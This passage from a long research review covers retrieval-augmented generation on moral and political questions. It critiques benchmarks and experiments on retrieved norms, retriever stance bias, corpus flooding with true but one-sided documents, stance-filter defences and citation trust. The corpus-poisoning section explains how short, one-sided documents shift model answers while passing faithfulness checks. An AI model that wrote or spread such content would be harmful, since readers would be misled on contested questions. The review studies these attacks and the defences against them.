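| Ten retrieved rules | 71.9 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 95.2 |
| The matching rule | 79.0 | 86.2 | 95.3 | 97.9 |

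On Scruples, ten retrieved rules improved Qwen's results about two-thirds as much as the matching rule did. Both models are small and well behind current ones. A leading model's training may already cover most of these norms, in which case the rules would help it less.

Some of the remaining errors came from applying a rule to the wrong person. One author had secretly read a partner's messages to an ex. The system retrieved a rule about leaving someone who repeatedly violates your privacy, and the model judged the author in the right, although the author had violated the partner's privacy. In another case, the system retrieved the matching rule against rushing into marriage, but the model still condemned an author who wanted to wait.

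### Where the Scruples verdicts and rules came from

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected the stories in *Scruples* from a forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users vote in the comments, and the most popular verdict becomes the story's label. In one story, the writer closed the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and a friend thought this was rude. All seven voters sided with the writer.

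An answer on Scruples therefore counts as correct if it agrees with a vote among Reddit users on posts from November 2018 to April 2019. A model that took the friend's side would be marked wrong, although many thoughtful people would agree with the friend. Lourie and colleagues say they are describing people's judgements, not prescribing any. They found that many situations divide people, and they warn that one community's norms may not suit another.

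The votes are also few, with a median of eight per story. If 60 percent of the forum would side with a story's author, eight randomly chosen voters would still come out against the author about 17 percent of the time and tie another 23 percent. So on divisive stories, some of the labels probably don't match the forum's opinion.

Scruples has no rules, so Han and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write one for each story. They followed a method from *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether models give consistent answers to reworded moral questions. In that method, the model writing the rule receives both a question and its answer. In one example, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, and the answer is never. The resulting rule, that cowardice saves you from fights you can't win, restates that answer in a more general form.

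For a Scruples story, the forum's verdict is the obvious counterpart to the answer. Han and colleagues publish their other prompts but not this one, and they don't report whether they gave Haiku the verdicts. If they did, the matching rule nearly states the verdict. If they didn't, the rule contains Haiku's own judgement of the story, and the experiment measures how much a weaker model improves when given a stronger model's judgement. Neither result would show that looking up a community's existing norms improves moral judgements.

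The published examples fit both possibilities. In one story, the narrator punched someone three times for rubbing snow in their face. Under the rule for that story, violence is wrong in response to minor provocations, "even if you have warned someone beforehand", a detail that almost certainly comes from the story. Qwen still got 21 percent of the verdicts wrong with the matching rule, so either the rules don't always reveal the verdict or Qwen often misapplied them.

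Han and colleagues also ran a fairer test, replacing the rules with 2,000 others derived from a separate collection of posts from the same forum. None of these rules was written for the stories being judged, which is closer to how a real system would work.

| Rules given to the model (Scruples) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.0 | 70.7 |
| Ten, from a collection that includes the matching rule | 71.9 | 70.9 | 76.7 |
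| Ten, from the separate collection | 65.9 | 66.5 | 72.0 |
| One, from the separate collection | 62.9 | 66.7 | 66.4 |

Qwen's gain with ten rules fell from 14 points to 8, and GPT-4o-mini's from 6 points to about 1. With a single rule from the separate collection, GPT-4o-mini did 4 points worse than with no rule. The two sets of rules may differ in quality, which could explain part of the drop. But much of the original gain evidently depended on having a rule written for the same story, which nobody using a real assistant will have. Even the fairer test takes its rules from the forum whose votes determine the answers counted as correct, so it can't show whether the rules would help people who don't share that forum's outlook.

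### NormAd's answers follow from its rules

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) clearly connects each rule to its answer, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the rule and story together to fit a given label. The model worked from a country's etiquette norms, taken from an Australian educational resource called the Cultural Atlas. The person in the story follows the rule if the label is "yes" and breaks it if the label is "no". In an example for Egypt, the rule is to leave a little food on your plate to show appreciation. Michael finishes everything at a friend's dinner party, so the answer is "no".

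Rao and colleagues point out that supplying the rule reduces the task to entailment, here meaning a check of whether the story fits the rule. Qwen's score of 95.3 percent therefore shows that it can nearly always tell whether someone followed a stated rule. The score does not depend on whether the rule is sensible or whether most Egyptians follow it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that norms vary within countries and that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant ones. They describe their test as a measure of how well models adapt to a culture, not a standard for how people should behave.

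The original dataset also has 815 neutral stories, in which the person neither follows nor breaks the rule. Han and colleagues left them out because a system could get them right only if it received an irrelevant rule. That makes sense for their design, but it removes 31 percent of the stories and means the experiment doesn't test whether a model notices that a rule doesn't apply. Rao and colleagues found that models did worst on these stories. Even with the rule supplied, the five best models averaged 42 percent, while people got 98 percent. If Qwen also scored 42 percent on them, its 95.3 percent would fall to about 79 percent over the full dataset. An assistant would often face such cases, since a retriever returns rules even when none is relevant.

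Within these limits, the NormAd result is encouraging for anyone who has already chosen which rules to follow. A traveller who wants to avoid offending an Egyptian host needs to know the local custom, and a small model that retrieves it will usually apply it correctly. The same should hold for a company's gift policy. As with the statute on assisted dying, the retrieved rule establishes what the code requires, but not whether the code is justified.

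### Worked examples instead of rules

A system can also retrieve past cases. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on first-person videos of everyday activities. Each question asks for the best next action and the best reason for it, often when two norms conflict. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wish to help competes with the need to keep a safe distance.

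In a test of retrieval, GPT-4o received the five most similar cases from the collection, with their answers, before each new case. It chose both the right action and the right reason 49.2 percent of the time, up from 39.8 percent without examples. People scored 92.4 percent. Five random cases raised GPT-4o's score only to 41.3 percent, so most of the gain came from the relevance of the examples. Han and colleagues report no comparable test with random rules.

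The improvement was uneven. When the task was to pick every acceptable action, not just the best one, GPT-4o's score fell from 59.6 to 56.2 percent when it was given the similar cases. The examples may have led it to treat one good answer as the only good answer.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried the method on videos from a robot assistant. GPT-4o's score rose from 1 correct answer out of 11 to 5, while people got 8. The paper's introduction describes this as nearly doubling performance, but 11 questions are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if retrieval corrected four answers and spoiled none, all four changes would be improvements one time in sixteen if each change were equally likely to help or hurt.

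Annotators in the United States provided the correct answers, and two of them had to agree on each one. When they disagreed, the researchers revised or rejected the question. The norms in these videos conflict, but unlike with contested questions, people largely agree on what to do.

### Norms that nobody has written down

Retrieval needs a collection of rules, and many communities never write theirs down. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out a group's norms by watching it. They made up 48 arbitrary norms that were unlikely to be in a model's training data, such as ending every message with "klomble". A newcomer agent running on a small Gemma model joined two other agents to answer difficult exam questions. If its message broke the group's norm, the others replied only "No response", so it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

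Remembering the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a component solely to work out the norm and edit the newcomer's messages to fit it. This helped, but the effect depended on the component's model. The newcomer followed the norm 69 percent of the time with Gemma 4 31B and about 35 percent with GPT-5 nano.

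The more revealing failure came when individual members had harmless habits. In one group the only enforced norm was to include a symbol, but members also tended to use a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The component's written description of the norm required all four. Making the habits more burdensome to copy, for example by having a member open with a sonnet when the newcomer had only 200 words, didn't make the models more selective. Young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying is burdensome.

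Because the norms were arbitrary, the models couldn't use any understanding of why people have them. Real norms are often easier to guess, but a system that compiled its own rules from forum posts would face the same difficulty, since posts show what people do but not always what others expect them to do. Wynn and colleagues note that stating the norm outright would turn their task into simple instruction-following. Normative RAG relies on somebody having already stated the norms, and whoever writes the collection decides which ones to include.

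### When retrieved rules conflict

No published experiment seems to have deliberately retrieved moral rules with opposite verdicts and measured what a model does with them. Han and colleagues say their two-part form may not capture conflicts or priorities between norms, among other things. Rezaei and colleagues come closest to such an experiment, but they don't report whether retrieval helped GPT-4o decide which norm should take priority. They did find that mistakes about priority made up a larger share of errors in better-performing models.

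The NormAd test may have accidentally contained conflicting rules. GPT-4-turbo had instructions to write rules that are appropriate in one country but inappropriate in others, and to leave out anything that identified the country. A search for the Egyptian dinner could therefore return another country's rule about finishing your plate, with nothing to show that it doesn't apply. This might partly explain why Qwen did slightly worse with ten rules than with one, although irrelevant rules could have had the same effect.

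Ranking moral rules by their similarity to a case can't resolve a real conflict between them. "Competent adults are entitled to decide how their lives end" and "doctors should never help to end a life" both fit a story about a dying patient who asks for a lethal prescription. A small difference in wording could determine which rule ranks first, and a system that retrieved only one rule would then base its verdict on that arbitrary difference.

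Scoring a model's choice between two conflicting rules would require a correct answer. Researchers could use a majority vote, but the score would then measure agreement with the voters. They could specify which rule takes priority, but that would only test whether the model can apply a rule it was given. They could avoid taking a side by measuring whether the answer mentions the conflict and whether the verdict changes when the order of the rules is reversed.

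## Experiments on politically contested questions

Most political questions have many documents on each side, so a retrieval system has to select a few. Researchers have measured which stances appear in the retrieved documents and how much a model's answer shifts when the mix of documents changes. Their experiments also raise the question of what mix a system should retrieve.

### Which stances the retriever returns

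Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, built a test called BERDS from 3,208 questions such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?" The questions come from opinion surveys, a debate website and a collection of opposing arguments. Each question has a list of perspectives, usually one in favour and one against. A retriever succeeds on a question only if its top five passages together express every perspective.

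| Corpus | Best retriever, top 5 passages | Other retrievers' top 100 passages, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Pages from a Google search on the question | 35.4% | 81.0% |
| A web snapshot of 906 million passages | 39.5% | 89.2% |

The last column shows that the web snapshot contained both sides of nearly nine in ten questions. The retrievers found both sides but ranked one too low. About two-thirds of the best retriever's top five passages expressed a listed perspective, so the results were mostly on topic but incomplete.

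When a retriever returned only one side, it was usually the supporting side. The wording of the query also affected the results. Searching for "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" returned more passages that agreed with that statement than searching for its opposite did.

Two remedies helped a little. One has GPT-4 write out likely perspectives and runs a search for each. The other, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), lowers a passage's score if it resembles those already chosen. On the web snapshot, the first raised one retriever's success rate from 30.6 percent to 33.7 percent, and MMR raised it to 33.6 percent.

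A small language model judged which passages expressed which perspectives. It agreed with human labels on 87.6 percent of 542 pairs, while a second person agreed with the first on 85.2 percent of a smaller sample. The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, though people often disagree about whether a passage expresses a view.

BERDS can't separate a retriever's bias from an imbalance in the corpus, since the web may contain more supporting passages. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed that imbalance in a test called PIR, which uses collections with equal numbers of documents from each side. Across six retrievers given neutrally worded queries, an average of 58.5 percent of the relevant arguments they found supported the claim. In a collection of news articles split evenly between left, centre and right, four of the six drew 38 to 44 percent of their relevant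 results from right-wing outlets. The other two found too few relevant articles for their shares to mean much.

All six retrievers are old. PIR doesn't explain the tilt to the right. A plausible cause of the tilt towards support is that texts defending a claim tend to restate it, while texts attacking it may discuss something else, such as the costs of the policy.

The effect of a slanted query is better established, and it persists in newer retrievers. For *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories. Each pair addresses the same aspect of the same story, with one question from a left-leaning asker and one from a right-leaning asker. In one pair, one asker asks whether a higher minimum wage is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the other asks whether it unfairly distributes job losses. The corpus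 had equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each story.

All six retrievers, including a commercial one from OpenAI, returned results that leaned further towards the asker's side. The same happened with 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums. Shared vocabulary explained only part of the effect, because a question's political lean could still be detected in its vector after controlling for the words used.

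This can be reasonable, since someone who asks about job losses probably wants articles about job losses. But two people who ask about the same policy in different ways will get different evidence, as Wong and colleagues found with searches on why a medical procedure is safe or dangerous, and neither will know what the other was shown.

### Adding true documents on one side

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested how far a model's answers follow the mix of documents it is given. They used 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. The corpus had about 35 documents per topic, including arguments from ProCon, a website that covers both sides of each issue.

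The researchers then simulated an attacker who tells no lies. For each topic, they had a language model rewrite genuine ProCon arguments into up to seven new documents, all on the same side. They made one corpus with extra supporting documents and another with extra opposing ones. Two people checked 252 of the 588 new documents and concluded, after resolving some disagreements, that the source passages backed every checkable claim in them. Nobody independently checked whether the ProCon passages were correct.

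For each question, the system retrieved five documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a short answer from them. GPT-5-mini then labelled the answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The stance score is

s = (supporting answers − opposing answers) / all valid answers,

so it runs from −1 to +1. Refusals and blocked answers don't count as valid. Suppose that, of 209 valid answers, 118 support the proposal in the question, 51 are neutral and 40 oppose it. Then

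s = (118 − 40) / 209 ≈ +0.373,

which is the score that Yang and colleagues measured with the largest number of supporting documents added. (They don't publish the split, so the three counts are invented.) With nothing added, the score was +0.043.

| Documents added per topic | Mean share of the topic's ProCon documents | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
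|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The answers moved further in both directions with each increase. Checking each claim against its source would not have caught this, because nothing in the new documents was made up. An answer based on them could score 1 for faithfulness.

Retrieval increased the imbalance. The added documents made up 18.9 percent of a topic's ProCon material, but when they were supportive, they accounted for an average of 1.74 of the five documents that reached the model, or 35 percent. When they were opposing, they accounted for 28 percent. The added documents were all between 45 and 82 words long, while the originals ranged from a line or two to several hundred words. Short, self-contained arguments may be easier for a retriever to match with a question, and anyone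 trying to influence answers could write them that way.

The score doesn't distinguish balanced answers from one-sided answers that cancel out. A system that gave a one-sided "yes" to half the questions and a one-sided "no" to the rest would score 0, the same as one that gave a balanced answer every time. The prompt also pushed the model towards taking a side by telling it to answer directly from the five documents and not to say that they were insufficient. An assistant that could run a second search, or point out that its sources were suspiciously uniform, might have shifted its answers less.

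### Two documents from each side

Yang and colleagues also tested a defence placed between the retriever and the generator. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then passes on the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If the top 20 include too few of any type, the system searches further down the ranking, as far as the fiftieth document. The researchers also added an instruction telling the model that the documents may be unbalanced.

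The researchers repeated the test at the 18.9 percent share with four other models. The defence brought most of the scores close to zero:

| Model | Supporting documents added | With the defence | Opposing documents added | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | +0.024 | −0.325 | +0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
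| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

Unlike the other models, Gemma barely moved in response to opposing documents, and the uncertainty range for its score of −0.095 just reaches zero. The gap between its two undefended scores is 0.41, about half the gap for DeepSeek, Kimi or Llama. Some models therefore follow the mix of documents much less closely than others, although Gemma also refused more questions, or had more answers blocked, than the rest.

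Most of the improvement came from choosing the documents. With supporting documents added, the warning alone lowered Claude's score from +0.373 to +0.256, and document selection alone lowered it to +0.153. Prompting a model to weigh both sides fairly can't supply arguments that the retriever left out.

MMR picks documents that differ in wording, but such documents can make different points and still all take the same side. It was less reliable than the stance filter. With opposing documents added, MMR passed only slightly fewer of them to the model than the filter did (0.90 per question against 0.99), but the answers still leaned to −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the filter without the warning.

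The classifier identified the stance of the added documents correctly about 90 percent of the time, but its mistakes could make the set of documents more one-sided. On a question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two documents as opposing because they were full of words like "condemns", when they were actually condemning online voting, which they contrasted with voting machines. The model ended up with four supporting documents, one neutral and none opposing.

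The filter also seems to help when nobody has tampered with the corpus. GPT-5.4, grading answers without knowing which system had produced them, gave the filtered answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 for covering the relevant arguments, compared with 4.0 for the unfiltered ones. Two human graders also marked the filtered answers higher on coverage. GPT-5.4's marks for accuracy and source support hardly differed. The extra classification adds little time, taking only about 1.5 percent as long as writing the answer.

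### Slanted facts from left, centre and right

A system that retrieves articles from all sides still has to select which facts to repeat. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, tested this selection with 1,907 questions about American political news. Each question came with three short articles on the same story, one from a left-leaning, one from a centrist and one from a right-leaning outlet, as rated by AllSides, a company that classifies news sources. Any one of the articles was enough to answer the question.

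GPT-4o-mini first answered each question using one article at a time. Software then split the answers into about 71,400 atomic facts and sorted them. About 47,000 were shared, meaning that more than one side reported them. About 19,200 appeared on only one side but were neutral, and about 5,200 appeared on only one side and were slanted. A fact counted as slanted if its selection or emphasis could sway how readers see the people or events involved, even if it was true. For example, annotators unanimously considered "President Trump supports anti-immigrant policies" slanted.

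Many cases are less clear. Three of five annotators considered the statement that certain errors "were described as 'fundamental'" slanted, and one of five objected to the statement that a man named Edward Gallagher had been demoted. Ten annotators labelled 594 facts, with five annotators per fact. Lai and colleagues report agreement of 0.46 by one method and 0.29 by another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

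Both figures come from the same votes. Two annotators gave the same label about 73 percent of the time. The higher figure assumes that chance alone would produce agreement half the time:

(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

But 74 percent of the votes were "not slanted", so two people voting at random in those proportions would agree 0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 62 percent of the time. This gives

(0.73 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.29.

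People only moderately agree on what counts as slant, even when they can see the other outlets' versions. A model judge labelled the full set and matched the annotators' majority verdict about as well as could be expected, but a slightly lower threshold would have added 1,731 facts to the slanted group, increasing it by a third. The totals therefore mean little on their own, and comparisons between models that share the same labels are more reliable.

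Each model then answered with access to all three articles. The early models reproduced roughly 50 to 60 percent of the slanted facts. In the main test, four models repeated more slanted facts from the right than from the centre, with gaps of 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Taken individually, each gap was within sampling error.

Newer and larger models showed a different pattern. On 500 of the questions, all six repeated slanted facts from the left least often. For Qwen3-32B, the shares were 51 percent from the left, 64 percent from the right and 65 percent from the centre, a gap that is hard to dismiss as noise. A political preference could explain the pattern, but so could the order of the articles. If they always came in the order Lai and colleagues list them, with the left first, the models may just have made more use of the articles that came last.

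### The order of the documents

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show that position can matter a good deal. They gave four open models questions with two equally plausible answers, one from each political side, and controlled which side's document appeared in each position. They then fitted the formula

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L.

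R is the lean of the answers over all the questions, and Eₚ is the average lean of the documents in position p. Both run from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The weight wₚ measures how strongly position p affects the model, and L is the model's lean when it has no documents.

Suppose the weights for three positions are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and L is −0.1. If every question comes with two right-leaning documents followed by a left-leaning one, then

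R = 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.3.

Moving the left-leaning document to the front gives

R = −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The documents haven't changed, but the answers now lean the other way. The real weights differ between models, and some are negative, so a document in that position pushes the answers slightly away from its own side. The formula successfully predicted the results of new arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. It is an approximation because it treats each document's influence as separate from the others'. It also describes forced choices between two options, which are simpler than ordinary answers. Still, a system with two documents per side could lean one way because it always lists the same side first. Shuffling the order would be an easy precaution.

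### Remedies that shorten the answer

Lai and colleagues tried four ways to reduce slant in two small models. Two changed only the prompt, either by explaining what left, centre and right coverage look like or by asking the model to be neutral. The other two trained the model to prefer the less slanted of two answers, either through a separate reward model (RLHF) or directly from the pairs (DPO). In the table, coverage is the proportion of shared and neutral facts that the answer includes, and the slanted share is the proportion of facts in the answer that are slanted.

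| Remedy | Llama-2-7B: coverage | Llama-2-7B: slanted share | Qwen2-7B: coverage | Qwen2-7B: slanted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 7.9% | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Explaining the labels | 43.7% | 7.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Asking for neutrality | 43.7% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| RLHF | 40.4% | 6.4% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 20.6% | 2.4% |

Every remedy lowered both the slanted share and coverage, with DPO having the largest effect on each. Lai and colleagues conclude that the models became less slanted mainly by saying less, which is a poor tradeoff for someone who wants to know what happened.

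Their figures for each side don't fit this explanation very well. After DPO, Qwen reportedly repeated more of the slanted facts from each side (for example, 69 percent of those from the centre, up from 61). If it repeated more slanted facts while their share of the answer fell to a quarter, the answer should contain over four times as many facts as before, even though it was supposed to have become shorter. Averaging over questions might explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it. The loss of coverage is clear, but the effect of DPO on each side is not.

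Both models are several generations old. The newer models in the study, none larger than 72 billion parameters, were no less slanted without a remedy. Current leading models might respond better to a request for neutrality. Yang and colleagues' warning to Claude Opus 4.8 reduced its lean, but only a little when the documents remained one-sided.

### Reproducing the spread of opinion

Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that the field is optimising for the wrong goal, because RAG wrongly assumes every question has one right answer. They surveyed 36 RAG evaluation tests and found only one designed for combining opinions. They count BERDS and PIR as partial exceptions, because these check whether each perspective appears but not how common it is.

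Their example contrasts the US corporate tax rate with what small business owners think of tax policy. More evidence about the tax rate should reduce uncertainty until one answer is left, while more evidence about the owners' views should show more accurately how they differ. A system that treats those differences as noise will report a consensus that doesn't exist.

This is a good argument, though "one right answer" isn't quite the problem. The question of what business owners think has a correct answer, which is how many are in favour and how many are against, but that answer doesn't settle whether the tax policy is good.

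Agrawal and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how well retrieved documents reflect the opinions in a corpus. Each opinion has a score from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). The distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other, counting both the share of opinions moved and how far they move. For example, half the reviews of a hotel might score +20 and half −20, while 80 percent of the retrieved reviews score +20 and the rest score −20. Matching the corpus means moving 30 percent of the retrieved reviews by 40 points, so the distance is 0.3 × 40 = 12.

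Before indexing, their own system uses a language model to split each post by topic and label the opinion expressed and the kind of author. They tested it on more than 10,000 documents from an online sellers' forum and on 6,256 reviews of three hotels.

| Collection | Distance with ordinary indexing | Distance with opinion labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' forum | 8.87 | 7.24 |
| Silverton, Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 |
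| Ambassador, Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 |
| Ala Moana, Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 |

The distance fell by between 18 and 48 percent. In a blind comparison on the forum questions, annotators preferred the new system's answers in 38 of 48 cases. The annotators, who were colleagues of the researchers at Amazon, judged which answer better reflected a diverse range of opinions. Their preference shows that the difference is visible, but it does not show that sellers would find the answers more useful. The researchers also chose topics on which opinions were known to vary. Some of the gain came from splitting the posts by topic. With one of the models used for labelling, splitting alone produced a wider spread of opinion than the full method did.

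Coverage of some groups of sellers fell. The retrieved posts represented 68 percent of the revenue bands into which the researchers had sorted sellers, down from 78 percent, and 76 percent of the experience levels, down from 81 percent. Among posts that mentioned the topic, however, coverage of both rose. The ordinary index had reached more kinds of seller partly by returning posts about something else. That is a reasonable explanation for the drop, but some small sellers' complaints may still no longer appear in the results.

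A more basic limit is that the corpus is only a proxy for the population. Sellers with a grievance are more likely to post on a sellers' forum than contented ones, so a system could match the forum's views perfectly and still misrepresent sellers as a whole. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this. A proper opinion poll, where one exists, would be a better source.

### Choosing a target

The filter in Yang's experiment gives each side equal space, while Agrawal and colleagues want space in proportion to how common an opinion is. A third option is to allocate space by the weight of the evidence. These three approaches can give quite different results on the same question.

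Suppose a town is considering a lower speed limit on residential streets, and a resident asks an assistant whether the town should do it. The corpus has 100 relevant documents, of which the assistant can read ten. Seventy of the 100, mostly comments on a drivers' forum, oppose the change, 20 support it and 10 are neutral. Six of the 100 are careful studies of towns that lowered their limits. Five of the studies found fewer serious injuries and one found no difference.

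| Target | What the assistant reads | What its answer is likely to convey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 4 for, 4 against, 2 neutral | The question is evenly disputed |
| Spread of opinion in the corpus | 2 for, 7 against, 1 neutral | Most people are against it |
| Weight of evidence | The 6 studies and the 4 best sources on journey times and costs | It would probably prevent injuries, at some cost to drivers |

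Every sentence in all three answers could be accurate and fully cited, but the documents in the corpus can't settle which answer the resident should get, because that depends on what people are entitled to in a public debate. Someone who thinks each position deserves a hearing, regardless of how many people hold it, would favor equal space. Someone who thinks an answer should reflect the community would favor proportional space, and someone who cares most about getting the consequences right would favor following the evidence.

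Each choice also gives someone power. If a system aims to match the spread of opinion in the corpus, whoever writes the most documents can shift its answers. For example, if a topic has 18 supporting and 17 opposing documents and an attacker adds seven supporting ones, about 60 percent are then supportive, and a system that reproduces that proportion has met its goal. Giving each side equal space resists this flooding, but it benefits anyone who can get a fringe view recognised as a side, because two documents are then enough to fill two of the five places. Following the evidence gives power to whoever judges the studies.

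Giving each side equal space also requires someone to define the sides. Most questions in BERDS have two perspectives because the researchers built them that way, but some, such as which alternative to Twitter is best, have many. On drug policy, a person who wants to legalise cannabis but keep heroin illegal would be hard to place using a classifier with only the labels "for" and "against". Lai and colleagues point out that the centre isn't automatically neutral either.

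Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues aim for equal numbers of answers from each side because they wrote questions on which both options are equally plausible. They state that equality is not a general requirement for other questions. The other targets would benefit from a similar caveat.

### False balance

Giving both sides equal space is wrong when a question has a well-established factual answer. If someone asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, a filter that requires two documents supporting a link will search as far as the fiftieth result to find them. The model would then read as much material claiming a link as denying one, and a reader could easily conclude that scientists are divided. This false balance creates a wrong overall impression even if the claim in each document is attributed correctly.

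Yang and colleagues designed their filter for questions with no widely accepted answer, so they aren't proposing to use it on vaccines. But a working system would need to distinguish contested questions from settled ones before applying the filter. It can't just count documents, because a determined group can publish many of them on a settled question. Cattan and colleagues' scheme for handling conflicting sources depends on the same kind of judgement.

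Representing the spread of opinion can go wrong in a similar way. Agrawal and colleagues describe a seller who asks what it costs to ship a small parcel and gets complaints about rising rates mixed in with the official price list. The complaints are useful if the seller wants to know how others feel about the prices, but they don't help the seller find out what the prices are.

Many political questions combine questions of fact and questions of value, so a single rule for the whole question is unattractive. In the speed-limit case, whether injuries fall is a factual question, and the studies should count for much more than the forum. Residents can reasonably differ on how many minutes of delay are worth one avoided injury, because that depends on their values. A sensible answer would follow the evidence on injuries, set out the competing views on the trade-off, and say roughly how many people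 hold each view if a good poll exists. None of the experiments above tested such answers. Scoring them would be harder than computing a stance score, because the judge would have to decide which parts of the answer are factual.

### What developers ask of their models

A developer could avoid choosing a target by having its model decline political questions, and Google does show fewer AI Overviews for them. OpenAI has argued against that approach. Its Model Spec is a formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, commits the company to "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, that version stated that "refusing to discuss a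 topic is itself a form of agenda" and asked models to discuss sensitive subjects objectively as long as doing so doesn't facilitate harm. OpenAI has since reorganised the document, so its current wording may differ.

A rule against refusing is easier to apply than a rule requiring objectivity, because anyone can see whether a model has answered. Whether the answer is objective depends on which target is chosen, and on the speed limit question, all three targets could reasonably be called objective.

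Refusals also complicate any test of political neutrality. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues score a refusal as zero, so a system that refused every question would appear perfectly balanced. They warn against treating such a score as evidence of fairness. Yang and colleagues exclude refusals from the stance score and report them separately, which is better because readers can then see whether a model became more balanced or just answered fewer questions.

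Whether a test allows search matters even more. Without search, a test roughly measures the model's own lean, the term L in the formula above. In Yang's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored close to zero with the original corpus and +0.373 after seven documents per topic were added, under the same instructions. A model could therefore do very well on a neutrality test without search and still give one-sided answers when it reads the web. With search on, the score would depend partly on what was online that day, so testers would need to save the retrieved pages for others to repeat the test. They would also need to ask each question in both a left-leaning and a right-leaning form, as Tang and colleagues did, because users rarely ask about politics in neutral terms.

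## Experiments on readers' trust and opinions

Citations protect readers only if they open the links, or at least trust well-cited answers more than badly cited ones. Researchers have tested this mostly by changing one feature of an answer or a search page and comparing how people respond.

### Links and trust

In the spring of 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults the text of nine Google AI Overviews (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Five were about policy disputes, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime. The others covered subjects such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score. One randomly chosen group saw the answers without links, and another saw the same text with clickable links.

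Links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. The effect on trust is small, about 7 percent of a standard deviation. It is also less certain than the published standard error suggests, because the main analysis treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments at random, about 3 percent of the reshuffles produced a difference in trust at least that large, which is still reasonable evidence of an effect. The same check undermines their finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, because 27 percent of the reshuffles produced a gap that large.

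To test the effect of bad links, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one in each of three answers shown to each person in the links group. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which is within sampling error. The true drop could be as large as about 0.05, roughly half of what the links had added. The other links in those answers still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when every citation is bad.

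Most participants probably never discovered the bad link. The group with links made only about one extra click for every three answers, and even participants whose first answer contained a bad link didn't trust that answer significantly less.

In one of the real overviews, Google answered a question about government policy to fight inflation by recommending higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, although the article's title alone revealed the mistake. Links had a significant effect on trust for only two of the other eight topics.

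Readers who check citations seem less swayed by them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations checked at least one. When they checked randomly attached citations, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking may have removed the trust that irrelevant citations would otherwise have added, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

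### Preferences for answers with more citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from users of a public website. Users typed in their own questions, received answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. The site gathered 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s and estimates the probability that answer A beats answer B as

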